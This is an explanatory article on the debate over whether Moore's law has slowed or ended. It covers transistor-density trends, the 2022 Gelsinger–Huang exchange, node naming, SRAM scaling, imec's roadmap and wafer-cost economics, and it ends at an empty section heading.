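# The debate over whether Moore's law has slowed or ended

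## What does Moore's law say, and who says it is dead?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is an electrical switch, and every processor or memory chip consists of very large numbers of them wired together. Gordon Moore, a chemist who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published a first version of the law in 1965 and revised it to a slower rate in 1975. The law describes an industry's output, not a physical principle, and chipmakers helped make it come true by using it as a timetable. Since the 2010s, executives and researchers have disagreed over whether the trend is alive, slowing or dead. They often mean different things by "Moore's law", because people use the name for trends in transistor counts, prices and computer speed.

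A chip begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. A factory uses light to print the same circuit onto the wafer many times, then cuts it into pieces called dies, each with a complete circuit. The die goes into a package, the housing that connects it to the circuit board. Manufacturing technology advances in generations, or process nodes, with names such as "5 nm" and "3 nm". These names no longer match the size of any part of the transistor. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* cites an industry roadmap in which the gates of neighbouring transistors at the 5 nm node sit 48 nm apart. The word "chip" is also imprecise, because in 1965 it meant one die in one package, whereas a large processor today may be a package containing several dies.

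### What Moore wrote

*Electronics* magazine wanted Moore to forecast the next ten years. According to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*, he drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) plotted the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest, rather than the most a factory could fit.

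The cost per component is lowest at a certain circuit size. Every chip needs a piece of silicon and a package, so adding components spreads those costs over more of them. But a larger circuit is more likely to contain a flaw, and one flaw can ruin the whole circuit. As circuits grow, yield (the share of dies that work) falls, and past some point the waste outweighs the saving. In 1965, Moore estimated that the cheapest size was 50 components and that this number had been doubling every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975.

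He also expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970. Together, his two figures for 1970 imply a chip with twenty times as many components as in 1965, at about twice the cost. So the law was compatible with rising chip prices from the start, as long as the price of each component fell.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed the roughly 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since the first planar transistor of 1959 to three causes. Larger dies accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100, the largest of the three, came from what he called "device and circuit cleverness", mostly the removal of wasted space between components. Moore thought that further work of this kind could yield at most another factor of four, so he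 predicted that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980.

That is the version people usually quote. As a formula it reads

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/2)

where N₀ is the number of transistors at the start and N(t) the number t years later. Starting from 65,000 in 1975, ten years bring five doublings, a factor of 32, and so about 2.1 million in 1985. Moore's own forecast was "several million", a little higher because he expected the old yearly pace to fade over a few years. The length of the doubling time matters a great deal over a decade: two years gives a factor of 32, and three years gives a factor of 10.

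Moore himself slowed the law once, halving its rate after only ten years, and no one declared it dead. Mollick (2006) found it curious that admirers still praised the law as a stable measure for companies to rely on. Whether a second change of rate would count as the law's end depends partly on how the terms are defined.

### Count, cost and speed

The 1965 article covered both more transistors per chip and cheaper transistors, and its phrase about minimum cost linked the two. Moore, quoted in The Chip Letter, complained that he "never said 18 months" and attributed the popular version, in which computer performance doubles in that time, to Dave House, a colleague at Intel. House had reasoned that the number of transistors doubled every two years and each transistor was also getting faster, so performance should double in less than two years.

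House's reasoning held for as long as Dennard scaling did. Under this rule, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, smaller transistors use proportionally less power, so power per unit of area stays constant. Moore had noticed the effect in 1965, when he wrote that shrinking a circuit would let it run "at higher speed for the same power per unit area".

The power that a switching transistor uses is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise the voltage by one volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of switchings per second. If a new node shrinks all lengths and the voltage to 0.7 of their old values, C falls to 0.7 and V² to about 0.5, while the smaller transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often. The power per transistor therefore halves. Each transistor also takes up half the area (0.7 × 0.7), so a square millimetre holds twice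 as many of them, all running faster, and gives off no more heat than before.

In the 2000s engineers could no longer cut the voltage, V, with every node, because a transistor that runs at too low a voltage does not shut off properly and leaks current even when idle. If V² stays at 1 in the same calculation, each transistor uses as much power as its predecessor in half the space, which doubles the heat per square millimetre. Even if the designer gives up the extra speed and keeps f constant, the heat per square millimetre rises by 40 per cent.

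The Chip Letter dates the end of Dennard scaling to about 2006, while Bob Colwell, a former chief architect at Intel, put it at 2004. *Beyond Moore's technologies* (Soloviev, Klenov and colleagues, 2017) quotes Colwell and adds that heat had limited clock frequencies to 4 or 5 GHz. In September 2022 Intel presented a desktop processor that ran at 5.8 GHz as the world's fastest, a small increase over five years in which transistor counts, on the two-year rule, should have risen more than fivefold. Designers used the added transistors for more processor cores instead. A program gains from extra cores only if programmers can divide its work among them, and Colwell complained that heat would prevent a chip from running all of its cores at once. Transistor counts could therefore keep doubling with rather little benefit to someone running an ordinary program.

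### Old forecasts of the end

Colwell made that remark in about 2013, when he also predicted that the law would end in 2020, at the 7 nm node. The semiconductor industry predicted in its 2015 roadmap that miniaturisation would reach its limit in 2021, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Declares Moore's Law Dead* (2022). Mark Bohr of Intel used to joke that the end was always ten years away.

Both dates have passed, and factories have moved on to 5 nm, 3 nm and beyond. The new node names alone don't prove the pessimists wrong. Colwell argued that each new node was only marginally better than the last, and HotHardware describes the roadmap's limit as the point where further shrinking no longer made economic sense.

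### The exchange of 2022

The best-known dispute over the law took place within about five weeks in 2022, between Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive of Intel, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia. Intel designs processors and makes them in its own factories. Nvidia designs graphics processors (GPUs), which render video games and run most AI models, and pays a foundry to make them.

Gelsinger spoke first, at the Hot Chips conference in August 2022, where he showed a slide titled "Moore's Law Alive and Well" (Gelsinger, 2022). He had already promised a "Super Moore's Law" in 2021 that would beat the two-year doubling, as Lilly reported in *Intel CEO Vows To Keep Moore's Law Going*. The slide plotted transistors per package, rising from 100 billion in 2022 to a hoped-for trillion in 2030. *Plotting Out a Path to the Trillion Transistor Era* (Electronic Design, 2022) reports that he said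 smaller and cheaper transistors would not be enough to get there, and that Intel would also have to join several dies in one package. Intel had already done this to reach 100 billion with Ponte Vecchio, a data-centre GPU assembled from many separate pieces of silicon.

His target implies slower growth than the slide's title suggests. A tenfold rise in eight years means doubling every 2.4 years. At the two-year doubling rate Moore predicted in 1975, 100 billion transistors would become 1.6 trillion by 2030.

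Huang made his remark in September, just after Nvidia had announced its RTX 40 series of graphics cards. The top model was priced at $1,599, and the two versions of the next model down at $1,199 and $899. Video Games Chronicle's *Declining GPU prices are a thing 'of the past', says Nvidia CEO* put the top card 7 per cent above its predecessor's launch price and the next model 29 per cent above (a figure that fits the cheaper version). When Gordon Ung of *PC World* asked about the prices, Huang replied that a wafer had become "a ton more expensive" and that Moore's law was dead. 80 Level's *NVIDIA CEO Says Moore's Law is Dead, GPU Prices Will Keep Increasing* quotes at length his explanation that every 18 months (House's figure, not Moore's) the same money used to buy a chip twice as fast, or half the money one just as fast, and that this had stopped.

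In the same answer, Huang said the new cards were vastly better than older ones at the same price. Both statements can be true only if the improvement came mainly from Nvidia's designs and not from cheaper transistors, and that is roughly Nvidia's sales argument.

TechPowerUp's *Moore's Law Alive and Well, We Will Exhaust the Periodic Table* (2022) reported that Gelsinger repeated his view at an Intel event for developers on 27 September, days after Huang spoke. He again raised the prospect of a trillion transistors per package.

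So the two men did not contradict each other. Imagine a package in 2030 with ten times the transistors of one from 2022, at ten times the price. Gelsinger's goal would be met and Huang's complaint would be entirely justified. Moore's original quantity, the number of components at which each one is cheapest, would have forced them onto common ground, but neither of them used it. (Whether a package is a fair thing to count, and what has happened to wafer prices, are questions about cost.)

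Each also had a commercial interest in his claim. Huang was defending a price rise. Digital Trends' *Nvidia says falling GPU prices are 'a story of the past'* pointed out that Nvidia and its partners had too many of the previous generation's cards in stock, and those look better value beside expensive new ones. In the longer run, Nvidia also benefits if customers believe that ordinary processors, Intel's main product, have stopped improving. Gelsinger was trying to turn Intel into a foundry for other companies' designs, and a foundry needs customers to believe that its future nodes will be worth waiting for. In the September speech, as recorded live by Intel communications manager Schultz (2022), the line about the law being alive is followed immediately by a promise that Intel "will be a great wafer foundry". Intel was also building factories in Arizona and Ohio and had pressed for the CHIPS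 Act, which set aside $52 billion of American public money for the semiconductor industry.

### What they have said since

The most interesting statement since then is Gelsinger's concession to an audience at MIT that the "golden era" of the law was over and that doubling now took closer to three years. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence* quotes him accurately and in full. The remark is usually dated to late 2023, when MIT posted a video and the press picked it up, but MIT News' *A glimpse inside Intel* shows that he gave the talk in March of that year.

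Intel kept making the two-year claim after Gelsinger had conceded the slowdown at MIT, and promised "2X every 2 years" on a slide in September 2023. The Chip Letter relied on the date of the video, so it mistook his remark for a retreat from that claim a few months after the slide.

On a charitable reading, his three years seem to refer to shrinking alone. At MIT he described the golden era as one in which each node shrank a transistor to 0.7 of its length and width, halving its area, and he kept the trillion-transistor goal in the same talk. Tom's Hardware also understood him this way. At his three-year rate, shrinking would take 100 billion transistors in 2022 to about 630 billion in 2030, and the rest of the trillion would have to come from more silicon in the package. He also acknowledged that the economics had shifted, with the cost of a modern factory having doubled to about $20 billion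 in seven or eight years.

He soon returned to the slogan in public. At the Computex trade show in 2024, TechCentral reported, he directly contradicted his rival: "Unlike what Jensen would have you believe, Moore's Law is alive and well." As evidence, he again cited the prediction of a trillion transistors in a package by the end of the decade. Fortune (2024) disagreed about the transistor count that autumn, writing that the law was no longer valid in the strict sense but that this hardly mattered while computing kept advancing.

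Gelsinger lost his post at Intel at the end of 2024, but he still campaigns for the law. He is now executive chairman of xLight, a start-up that wants to use particle accelerators to make the light that factories use to print circuits, so he still has a commercial interest in the law, as he did at Intel. In December 2025 he described keeping Moore's law going as his "long-term mission", according to AI News' *Pat Gelsinger wants to save Moore's Law* (2025). Intel has a more immediate worry, which is how many wafers it can make. Its chief technology officer told Patel (2026), in *What will computer chips look like in 2045?*, that with the world's present stock of chipmaking tools the company could only double its output of the most advanced wafers.

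Huang still held this view in March 2026, when he said in a keynote that the law "has run out of steam" and again defined it by performance at a constant price (transcript in Nvidia, 2026). This time he also estimated that better transistors alone would have made one recent generation of Nvidia's systems about 1.5 times as fast as the one before, and he claimed a 35-fold gain in performance per watt. The 35-fold figure is for running AI models on a whole rack of processors with software tuned for the job, so it does not apply to computers in general.

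Two months earlier, in remarks quoted by Business Chief's *Jensen Huang's CES Spotlight*, Huang had said that Nvidia's new Rubin chips had only 1.6 times as many transistors as the previous generation, and that their large gain in performance came from their design. If a generation lasts about two years, that is a doubling roughly every three years. Gelsinger gave the same rate at MIT, though Huang's figure covers only one company's product line.

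## Are transistors still getting denser at the old rate?

The density of logic, the circuits that do a processor's computing, used to double about every two years. Between 2018 and 2025 it doubled roughly every four years. SRAM, the fast memory on the same die, has almost stopped getting denser. Transistor counts per processor have stayed closer to the old trend, but a count can also rise if the processor contains more silicon.

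### Why node names don't help

According to *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020), by the journalist Samuel K. Moore (not Gordon Moore, for whom the law is named), a node's name referred until the mid-1990s to two roughly equal lengths on the chip. These were the length of the transistor's gate, which switches the current on and off, and half the distance from one metal wire to the next. Each new node cut both by 30 per cent, which doubled the density.

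Chipmakers then began to shorten gates faster than everything else, because a shorter gate switches faster. At the 130 nm node, the gates were only 70 nm long. Leakage later kept chipmakers from shortening gates much further, and the dimensions became larger than the node name. At Intel's 22 nm node, introduced in 2011, the gates measured 26 nm and half the wire spacing was 40 nm. Marketing departments still multiplied the number in the name by 0.7 for each new node.

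In *Let's clear up the node naming mess* (2017), Bohr complained that some companies had moved to a new node name with little or no increase in density. He had a stake in the issue because he was in charge of process architecture at Intel, and its rivals' smaller node numbers made its factories look less advanced. In 2021, Intel followed its rivals and renamed an improved version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7".

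Measured transistor density rose about threefold from the 7 nm node to the 2 nm node. It would have risen about twelvefold (3.5 × 3.5) if node names still described lengths.

### Measuring density

Bohr rejected the obvious measure of density, a chip's transistor count divided by its area, because the result depends heavily on what the chip is for. A designer can change the figure by adding more cache, or by spacing circuits out to make them faster, even if the manufacturing technology stays the same.

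He proposed measuring two standard cells instead, the ready-made blocks from which designers assemble logic. One is a NAND gate with two inputs, a very small circuit of four transistors. The other is a scan flip-flop, a larger circuit that stores one bit and that engineers can read out when testing the chip. His formula is

density = 0.6 × (transistors in the NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in the flip-flop ÷ its area)

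The weights reflect the mix of very small and very large cells in a typical design.

For Intel's 10 nm process, for example, WikiChip, an online encyclopedia of chips, gives a cell height of 272 nm and a gate pitch (the distance from one gate to the next) of 54 nm. The NAND gate is three pitches wide, two for its working gates and one for a dummy gate that separates it from its neighbour. Its area is therefore 162 × 272 nm, or 0.044 square micrometres. It contains four transistors, so its density is about 91 million transistors per square millimetre. WikiChip gives a weighted total of 100.8 million, which implies about 116 million for the flip-flop.

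No real processor reaches the density that the formula gives for its node. Designers have to leave space around hot spots and spread out the parts that run fastest. The formula also leaves out analog circuits, which handle continuous signals rather than ones and zeros, and SRAM, which Bohr wanted companies to report separately. A manufacturer can also choose to accept a lower density. WikiChip lists Intel's original 14 nm process at 44.7 million transistors per square millimetre and a later version, 14++, at 37.2 million.

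Other engineers doubted that one number was enough. Paolo Gargini, who leads an industry roadmap, suggested three: the gate pitch, the metal pitch (the distance from one wire to the next) and the number of layers of transistors. In his notation, the 5 nm node became "G48M36T1". Academics at Berkeley and Stanford preferred to state the densities of logic, main memory and the connections between them. Michael Mayberry, then Intel's chief technology officer, told Samuel Moore that no single number could capture how good a node is, since customers also care about performance, power and cost. That is a fair objection to ranking factories by density, but it matters less when the question is about density itself. Outsiders can also check Bohr's formula by taking a chip apart.

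### From gains to doubling times

A density gain means little until one knows how long it took. The conversion is

doubling time = years × ln 2 ÷ ln(gain)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A node with 1.6 times the density of one three years older sounds like a big improvement, yet it corresponds to a doubling every 4.4 years.

Intel's figures at WikiChip show that its pace slowed after 2014 because its next node was late. Density rose from 16.5 million transistors per square millimetre at 22 nm in 2012 to 44.7 million at 14 nm in 2014, faster than Moore's law requires. The 10 nm node again more than doubled density, but it didn't reach the market in volume until 2019, five years after 14 nm.

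Samuel Moore puts the industry's leading-edge density at about 100 million transistors per square millimetre at the 7 nm node. For 2 nm, All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* cites an estimate of around 313 million for high-density logic by TechInsights, a chip-analysis firm. A roadmap from imec, a Belgian research institute that develops manufacturing technology with the chip industry, dates the two nodes to 2018 and 2025. On these figures, density grew 3.1 times in seven years, whereas doubling every two years would have increased it elevenfold. The implied doubling time is 4.3 years. The 7 nm figure is a round number, but if the true value was 90 million, the doubling time would still be 3.9 years.

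| Quantity | Period | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic density, Intel 22 nm to 14 nm | 2012–2014 | 2.7× | 1.4 years |
| Logic density, Intel 14 nm to 10 nm | 2014–2019 | 2.3× | 4.3 years |
| Logic density, 7 nm to 2 nm | 2018–2025 | 3.1× | 4.3 years |
| SRAM density, 5 nm to 3 nm | 2020–2023 | about 1× | none |
| Whole die, half logic and half SRAM (invented example) | 3 years | 1.2× | 10 years |

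### SRAM

The last two rows of the table show why a better logic process can disappoint its buyers. An SRAM cell uses six transistors to hold one bit, and a processor's caches contain millions of these cells in a regular grid. For a long time this made SRAM the densest part of a chip. At Intel's 10 nm node, a cell occupied 0.0312 square micrometres, or 192 million transistors per square millimetre, nearly twice the figure for logic. In a test array that Samuel Moore describes, TSMC's 5 nm process reached 286 million per square millimetre, or about 0.021 square micrometres per cell.

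Progress in shrinking SRAM cells then stalled. Mujtaba reports in *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won’t Arrive Till 2034*, using imec's roadmap, that the cell's area was stable at the 3 nm node. (His statement that SRAM cells halved in area every year from 1998 to 2010 must be a slip, because that would have made them 4,096 times smaller in twelve years.) By 2 nm, logic was denser than SRAM had been at 5 nm.

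Logic could keep shrinking because engineers kept finding waste in its cells, for instance by removing a dummy gate or running fewer wires across each cell. An SRAM cell had little waste to begin with, and WikiChip notes that placing wires closer together doesn't help it the way it helps logic. The cell's transistors also have to match closely for it to hold its bit, and matching them gets harder as they shrink.

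Memory cells probably did not shrink much between the 5 nm and 2 nm generations. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) puts the density of embedded memory at 2 nm at roughly 40 megabits per square millimetre. TSMC's 5 nm cells, tiled edge to edge, would already have held 48 megabits in the same area. A working memory loses some area to control circuits, so comparing the two figures does not show exactly how much the cell has shrunk.

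The effect on a whole die depends on how much of it is memory. If a die that is half logic and half SRAM moves to a process with 1.6 times the logic density and the same SRAM density, the logic shrinks from 50 to 31 per cent of the original die area, while the memory stays at 50 per cent. The new die has 81 per cent of the original area, so it is 1.23 times as dense. If the new process took three years to develop, the die's density doubles every ten years at that rate.

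### The MIT processor database

Much of the public argument is about transistor counts rather than densities, and since November 2026 the MIT processor database has been a better source for those counts. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the efficiency of computing, began collecting processor data with Zachary Schmidt about five years earlier, with money from a client at Sony PlayStation. They later worked with Neil Thompson's group at MIT. In *MIT processor database just released*, Koomey (2026) says that the database was released publicly on 17 November and covers CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every computer, and GPUs, with other types of chip to follow.

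In *What's next for computing?* (2026), Koomey writes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing" and that the data, which run to 2025, prove it. His main graph covers only CPUs and plots the geometric mean of their transistor counts for each year from 1975. The geometric mean is the average taken on a logarithmic scale, so one giant chip influences it less than it would the arithmetic mean. For three chips with 1, 10 and 100 billion transistors, the geometric mean is 10 billion and the arithmetic mean is 37 billion. The graph also has a regression line fitted to the whole period and a line that doubles every two years.

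The comparison between those two lines does not by itself show that the pace has slowed, because a straight line on a logarithmic scale has one slope for all fifty years. If it is flatter than the two-year line, the average pace since 1975 was slower than a doubling every two years, but the pace could always have been a little slower. Evidence of a slowdown has to come from the yearly means, if the recent ones fall below the trend of the earlier ones.

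The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026) ran that kind of test on a different sample, the microprocessors in Wikipedia's table of transistor counts. The analysis is automated and deserves less trust than a curated database. It finds that counts doubled every 2.12 years from 1970 to 2026, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.05 to 2.20. Fifty years at that steady pace would leave counts at little more than a third of what the two-year rule predicts, even without any slowdown. Splitting the sample at the median year gives a doubling time of 2.08 years for the earlier half and 2.44 for the later half, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.16).

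The sample seems too scattered to show whether the law still holds, although the site concludes in its headline that it does. In the later half, the fitted line explains only 35 per cent of the variation, down from 88, and the list now mixes very different products under the name of microprocessor. A doubling time of 2.44 years, if real, would also be a meaningful slowdown, since it gives growth by a factor of 17 over a decade instead of 32.

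Koomey's choice of averages also matters, because an average depends on which products companies launch in a given year. A run of small, cheap processors would lower it even if factories could make far bigger ones. Record chips show what is possible, whatever the price. In 1965, Gordon Moore plotted the number of components per chip at which each component cost the least. An average over products that people buy is probably closer to this than record chips are, though neither measure is the same.

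GPUs don't seem to have avoided the slowdown, even though data centres will pay for very large ones. According to Huang, Nvidia's Rubin generation has 1.6 times as many transistors as its predecessor.

The most serious problem with judging density by transistor counts is that a chip's count is its density multiplied by its area. Gordon Moore credited larger dies with a factor of 20 in the growth up to 1975, and they kept contributing for another two decades. Before the 350 nm node of the mid-1990s, density doubled only about every three years, and growing dies made up the difference. The "old rate" of doubling every two years therefore applied to density for only part of the law's history.

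The same thing seems to be happening again. If transistor counts double every 2.44 years and logic density every 4.3, the silicon area per processor has to double about every six years. A single die can't keep growing at that rate, because the machines that print circuits expose at most about 858 square millimetres at a time. Koomey is therefore probably right that the law is slowing, but the density figures support this better than his graph of transistor counts does.

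### What makes further shrinking hard

Light is one limit. The finest line that a printing machine can draw is

line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the process and is about 0.32 here. The most advanced machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. With an aperture of 0.33 they draw lines of 13 nm, so a line and the gap beside it take 26 nm. The wires at the 2 nm node are already closer than that, at 22 nm by Always Be Curious' account, and a manufacturer has to print them in more than one step or find some other trick. Newer machines with an aperture of 0.55 get down to 8 nm, or a pitch of 16. A proposed aperture of 0.75 would give about 6 nm on the same formula. In 2020 Gargini expected lithography to reach its limit around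 2029.

The transistor itself sets another limit. When the gate is very short, it can't fully control the channel beneath it, and current leaks through even when the transistor is off. Engineers responded by wrapping the gate around more of the channel. In the FinFET, which Intel adopted in 2011, the gate covers three sides of an upright fin of silicon. In the nanosheet transistors of the 2 nm generation, it surrounds the channel completely, so it can't be wrapped any further. The gates also need insulation and electrical contacts between them, and contacts conduct worse as they get smaller.

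Thinner copper wires also have more resistance, which slows signals and turns more energy into heat. Mujtaba describes plans to replace copper with ruthenium from about 2031 and to leave air gaps between the wires. Power supplied from the front of the wafer has to pass through 15 or more layers of wiring to reach the transistors. Chipmakers have begun to supply it from the back instead, which also frees space at the front. Imec's former chief executive, Luc Van den hove, called the difficulty of getting power into a chip and heat back out a "power wall".

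The size of atoms, an often-cited limit, is a more distant worry because the node called "1 nm" will have gates 42 nm apart. A transistor that actually measured 1 nm would be nearly impossible to make, since that is the width of about five silicon atoms.

### Imec's roadmap to 2038

Imec's May 2026 roadmap is the best argument that density will keep rising. It gives the gate pitch and standard-cell height for each node, which multiplied together show how much area a given logic cell needs. TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) lists most of the values, and Always Be Curious has those for the 2 nm node. The "A" in the later node names stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre.

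| Node | Year | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density compared with N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2× |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4× |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2× |

The gate pitch hardly changes, reaching 42 nm at the A10 node in about 2030 and staying there until A5. Nearly all the gain in density comes from shorter cells, which is why *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) describes imec as redefining Moore's law around cell size. Designers first reduce the number of wires running across each cell, from six at N2 to four and a half at A7. After that, they have to stack the two kinds of transistor in a logic gate instead of placing them side by side.

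An increase of 3.2 times in twelve years is a doubling about every seven years. The old rate would give an increase of 64 times. The calculation assumes that cells stay the same number of gates wide, so better layouts could raise density a little further. Even so, density in imec's optimistic case grows more slowly than it has over the past seven years.

The dates have also tended to slip. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* describes an earlier imec roadmap that planned stacked transistors for 2028. In mid-2026 imec expected them in about 2033, and in November its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said 2036, according to 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026). Bits&Chips once reported that the A2 node would arrive in 2036, but it is now expected in about 2041. TSMC has built a stacked test circuit of around 1,000 transistors, while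 a large processor has tens of billions.

The latest delay may not change the table much, because the A5 node is still due in 2036. But Mujtaba reports a version of the roadmap in which development of A3 finishes only in 2040. On that schedule, density would double about every eight years. In 2020, imec expected density to roughly follow Moore's law for another eight to ten years. It now concedes, in *Is Moore's law dead?*, that the law in its traditional sense "may be slowing down".

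## Are transistors still getting cheaper, and do chiplets and stacking help?

Based on reported wafer prices, a logic transistor costs about as much at the 2 nm node as at 7 nm, and a transistor in on-chip memory probably costs more than at 5 nm. In earlier decades the cost of a transistor fell by 20 to 30 per cent a year. Chiplets waste less silicon than one large die, and stacking fits more transistors into the same space, but neither has made the cost of processors fall steadily again.

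### The cost formula

A company that uses a foundry usually pays by the wafer. Some of the wafer's area is lost at the round edge, where dies are incomplete, and some of the complete dies don't work. The rest holds a certain number of transistors per square millimetre, so

cost per transistor = wafer price ÷ (usable wafer area × yield × transistor density)

The wafers are all 300 mm across, so their usable area hardly changes between nodes. At equal yield, the cost per transistor therefore depends only on wafer price and transistor density. If a wafer costs 1.5 times as much and density is 1.15 times as high, each transistor costs 1.5 ÷ 1.15 = 1.30 times as much.

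Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, uses a version of this formula to explain the old trend. Each node halved the area of a transistor, while the cost of processing a square millimetre of silicon stayed nearly constant over the long run. Processing became more expensive with every node, but the industry occasionally moved to larger wafers, which cost less per unit of area. The cost of a transistor therefore halved with each node, a fall of 21 per cent a year if nodes arrive every three years and almost 30 per cent if they arrive every two.

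Chipmakers last moved to larger wafers, from 200 to 300 mm, around 2002. In 2005 Intel expected 450 mm wafers to arrive with its 22 nm node, but it launched that node in 2012 without them, and they had still not appeared by 2020.

### What wafers cost now

TSMC does not comment on its prices, and large customers such as Apple reportedly pay less than others. The figures below are rumours collected in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers*.

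| TSMC node | Year | Rumoured price per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | $2,000 |
| 28 nm | 2014 | $3,000 |
| 10 nm | 2016 | $6,000 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $10,000 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,000 |
| 3 nm | 2022 | $18,000–20,000 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | $30,000 |
| A16 (1.6 nm) | 2026 | $45,000 |

The last figure is the shakiest, because the newspaper that reported it did not name the node.

From 7 nm to 2 nm, the price of a wafer tripled while logic density rose by a factor of 3.1. With perfect yield and no loss at the wafer's edge, a billion logic transistors would have cost $1.41 at 7 nm and $1.36 at 2 nm. That is a fall of 4 per cent in seven years, or somewhat more after inflation. At 20 per cent a year, the fall would have been 79 per cent. SRAM density has barely changed since 5 nm, so a bit of cache may now cost nearly twice as much as it did at that node.

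The move from 3 nm to 2 nm may have made transistors slightly cheaper or slightly more expensive, depending on the price of a 3 nm wafer. Supply-chain sources cited by TrendForce put that price at $25,000 to $27,000, and the price of a 2 nm wafer at roughly $30,000. If density rises by a factor of 1.15, as in the example above, a 2 nm transistor would cost between 3 per cent less and 4 per cent more than a 3 nm one.

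If both sets of figures are right, the gap narrowed because 3 nm wafers rose in price after launch, which is unusual. Flamm cites a study in which quality-adjusted prices for foundry wafers halved between 2004 and 2010. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) predicted a further rise for the same node. According to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026), foundries have told chip designers to expect increases of 10 to more than 20 per cent in 2027.

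Wang (2026) reports in *AI demand pushes TSMC, Samsung to raise foundry prices* that demand for AI chips has given TSMC and Samsung more power to set prices. A wafer's price is therefore a poor guide to what it costs to make. The foundry's cost per transistor could be falling while its customers pay more. Price increases caused by a shortage can also reverse when the shortage ends, unlike those caused by costly manufacturing steps.

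### Did the fall stop at 28 nm?

Zvi Or-Bach (2014) called 28 nm "effectively the last node of Moore's Law". He argued that designers would still be able to double the number of transistors on a chip, but no longer at lower cost. The consultancy McKinsey had warned in 2013 that cost reductions could flatten below 28 nm.

Or-Bach's case rested heavily on the parts of a chip that don't shrink. He cited estimates that SRAM filled more than 65 per cent of an average system-on-chip (a die that combines a processor with most of a device's other circuits), and that analog circuits and external connections filled another 10 per cent. Moving from 28 nm to 16 or 14 nm would make logic at best four times as dense, but SRAM only 1.1 times. If the analog part doesn't shrink at all, the new die needs

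0.65 ÷ 1.1 + 0.10 + 0.25 ÷ 4 = 0.75

of the old area. A rise of one third in the wafer price would cancel the whole saving.

Or-Bach had a commercial interest in the argument. He runs MonolithIC 3D, a company that promotes stacked transistors, and his article ends by recommending that the industry stay at 28 nm and adopt stacking. However, his data came largely from other companies, and Flamm notes that Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom had all complained publicly that their foundry costs were falling more slowly or not at all.

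Milind Shah, Google's head of chip packaging, supported the claim at the 2023 IEDM electronic devices conference. His chart sets the cost of 100 million gates at 28 nm to 1 and plots later nodes relative to it. (A gate here is a small logic circuit, not the part of a transistor also called a gate.) Under the old rule, each node should have cut the cost to 0.7 times that of the previous one. Shah found that the cost had stayed flat, and Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes the curve as flat or even rising.

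The rumoured wafer prices don't quite fit a flat line. Between 28 nm and 7 nm, the price rose 3.3 times, while density probably rose at least sixfold, since TSMC's 28 nm process was presumably no denser than Intel's 22 nm process. The cost of a logic transistor should therefore have fallen by about 45 per cent over four nodes, compared with 76 per cent under the old rule. The discrepancy is hard to resolve because a normalised chart doesn't show its assumptions about yield or production volume. A safer reading than Shah's seems to be that the decline in cost slowed sharply at 28 nm and stalled after 7 nm.

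### Intel's answer

Intel said its cost per transistor was still falling. William Holt, then head of its manufacturing, conceded in *Moore's Law* (2016) that the cost per area of silicon was rising faster than before, but argued that transistor density was rising faster still. By Flamm's reading of a chart of Intel's figures, processing a square millimetre of silicon cost 29 per cent more at 14 nm than at 22 nm, while the cost per transistor fell by 38 per cent.

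Flamm had reason to distrust the series. In 2012, Intel showed investors a chart in which a transistor at 22 nm cost 11 per cent as much as one at 90 nm. In the 2015 version of the same history, the figure was 26 per cent. The decline in cost was slowing in the earlier chart but speeding up in the revised one. Flamm thinks Intel switched from the density of its actual processors to a theoretical density based on standard cells, which no real processor reaches.

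Intel forecast that the next node, 10 nm, would cut the cost per transistor by 41 per cent. Even if that was correct, the long wait for the node reduced the annual fall in cost to 9.7 per cent.

Still, Intel and the foundries' customers may both have been right about their own costs. Before making a new design, a manufacturer needs a set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. Flamm puts a set at $10–18 million for the 14 nm node, compared with less than $1 million at 130 nm. The 14 nm set adds $2,000 to $3,600 per wafer if spread over 5,000 wafers, but at most $36 if spread over 500,000. Intel sold hundreds of millions of processors a year, so masks added little to the cost of each one, but they could make a smaller company's product unprofitable. Some cost charts include masks and design work, while others cover only wafer processing.

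### What the price indexes measure

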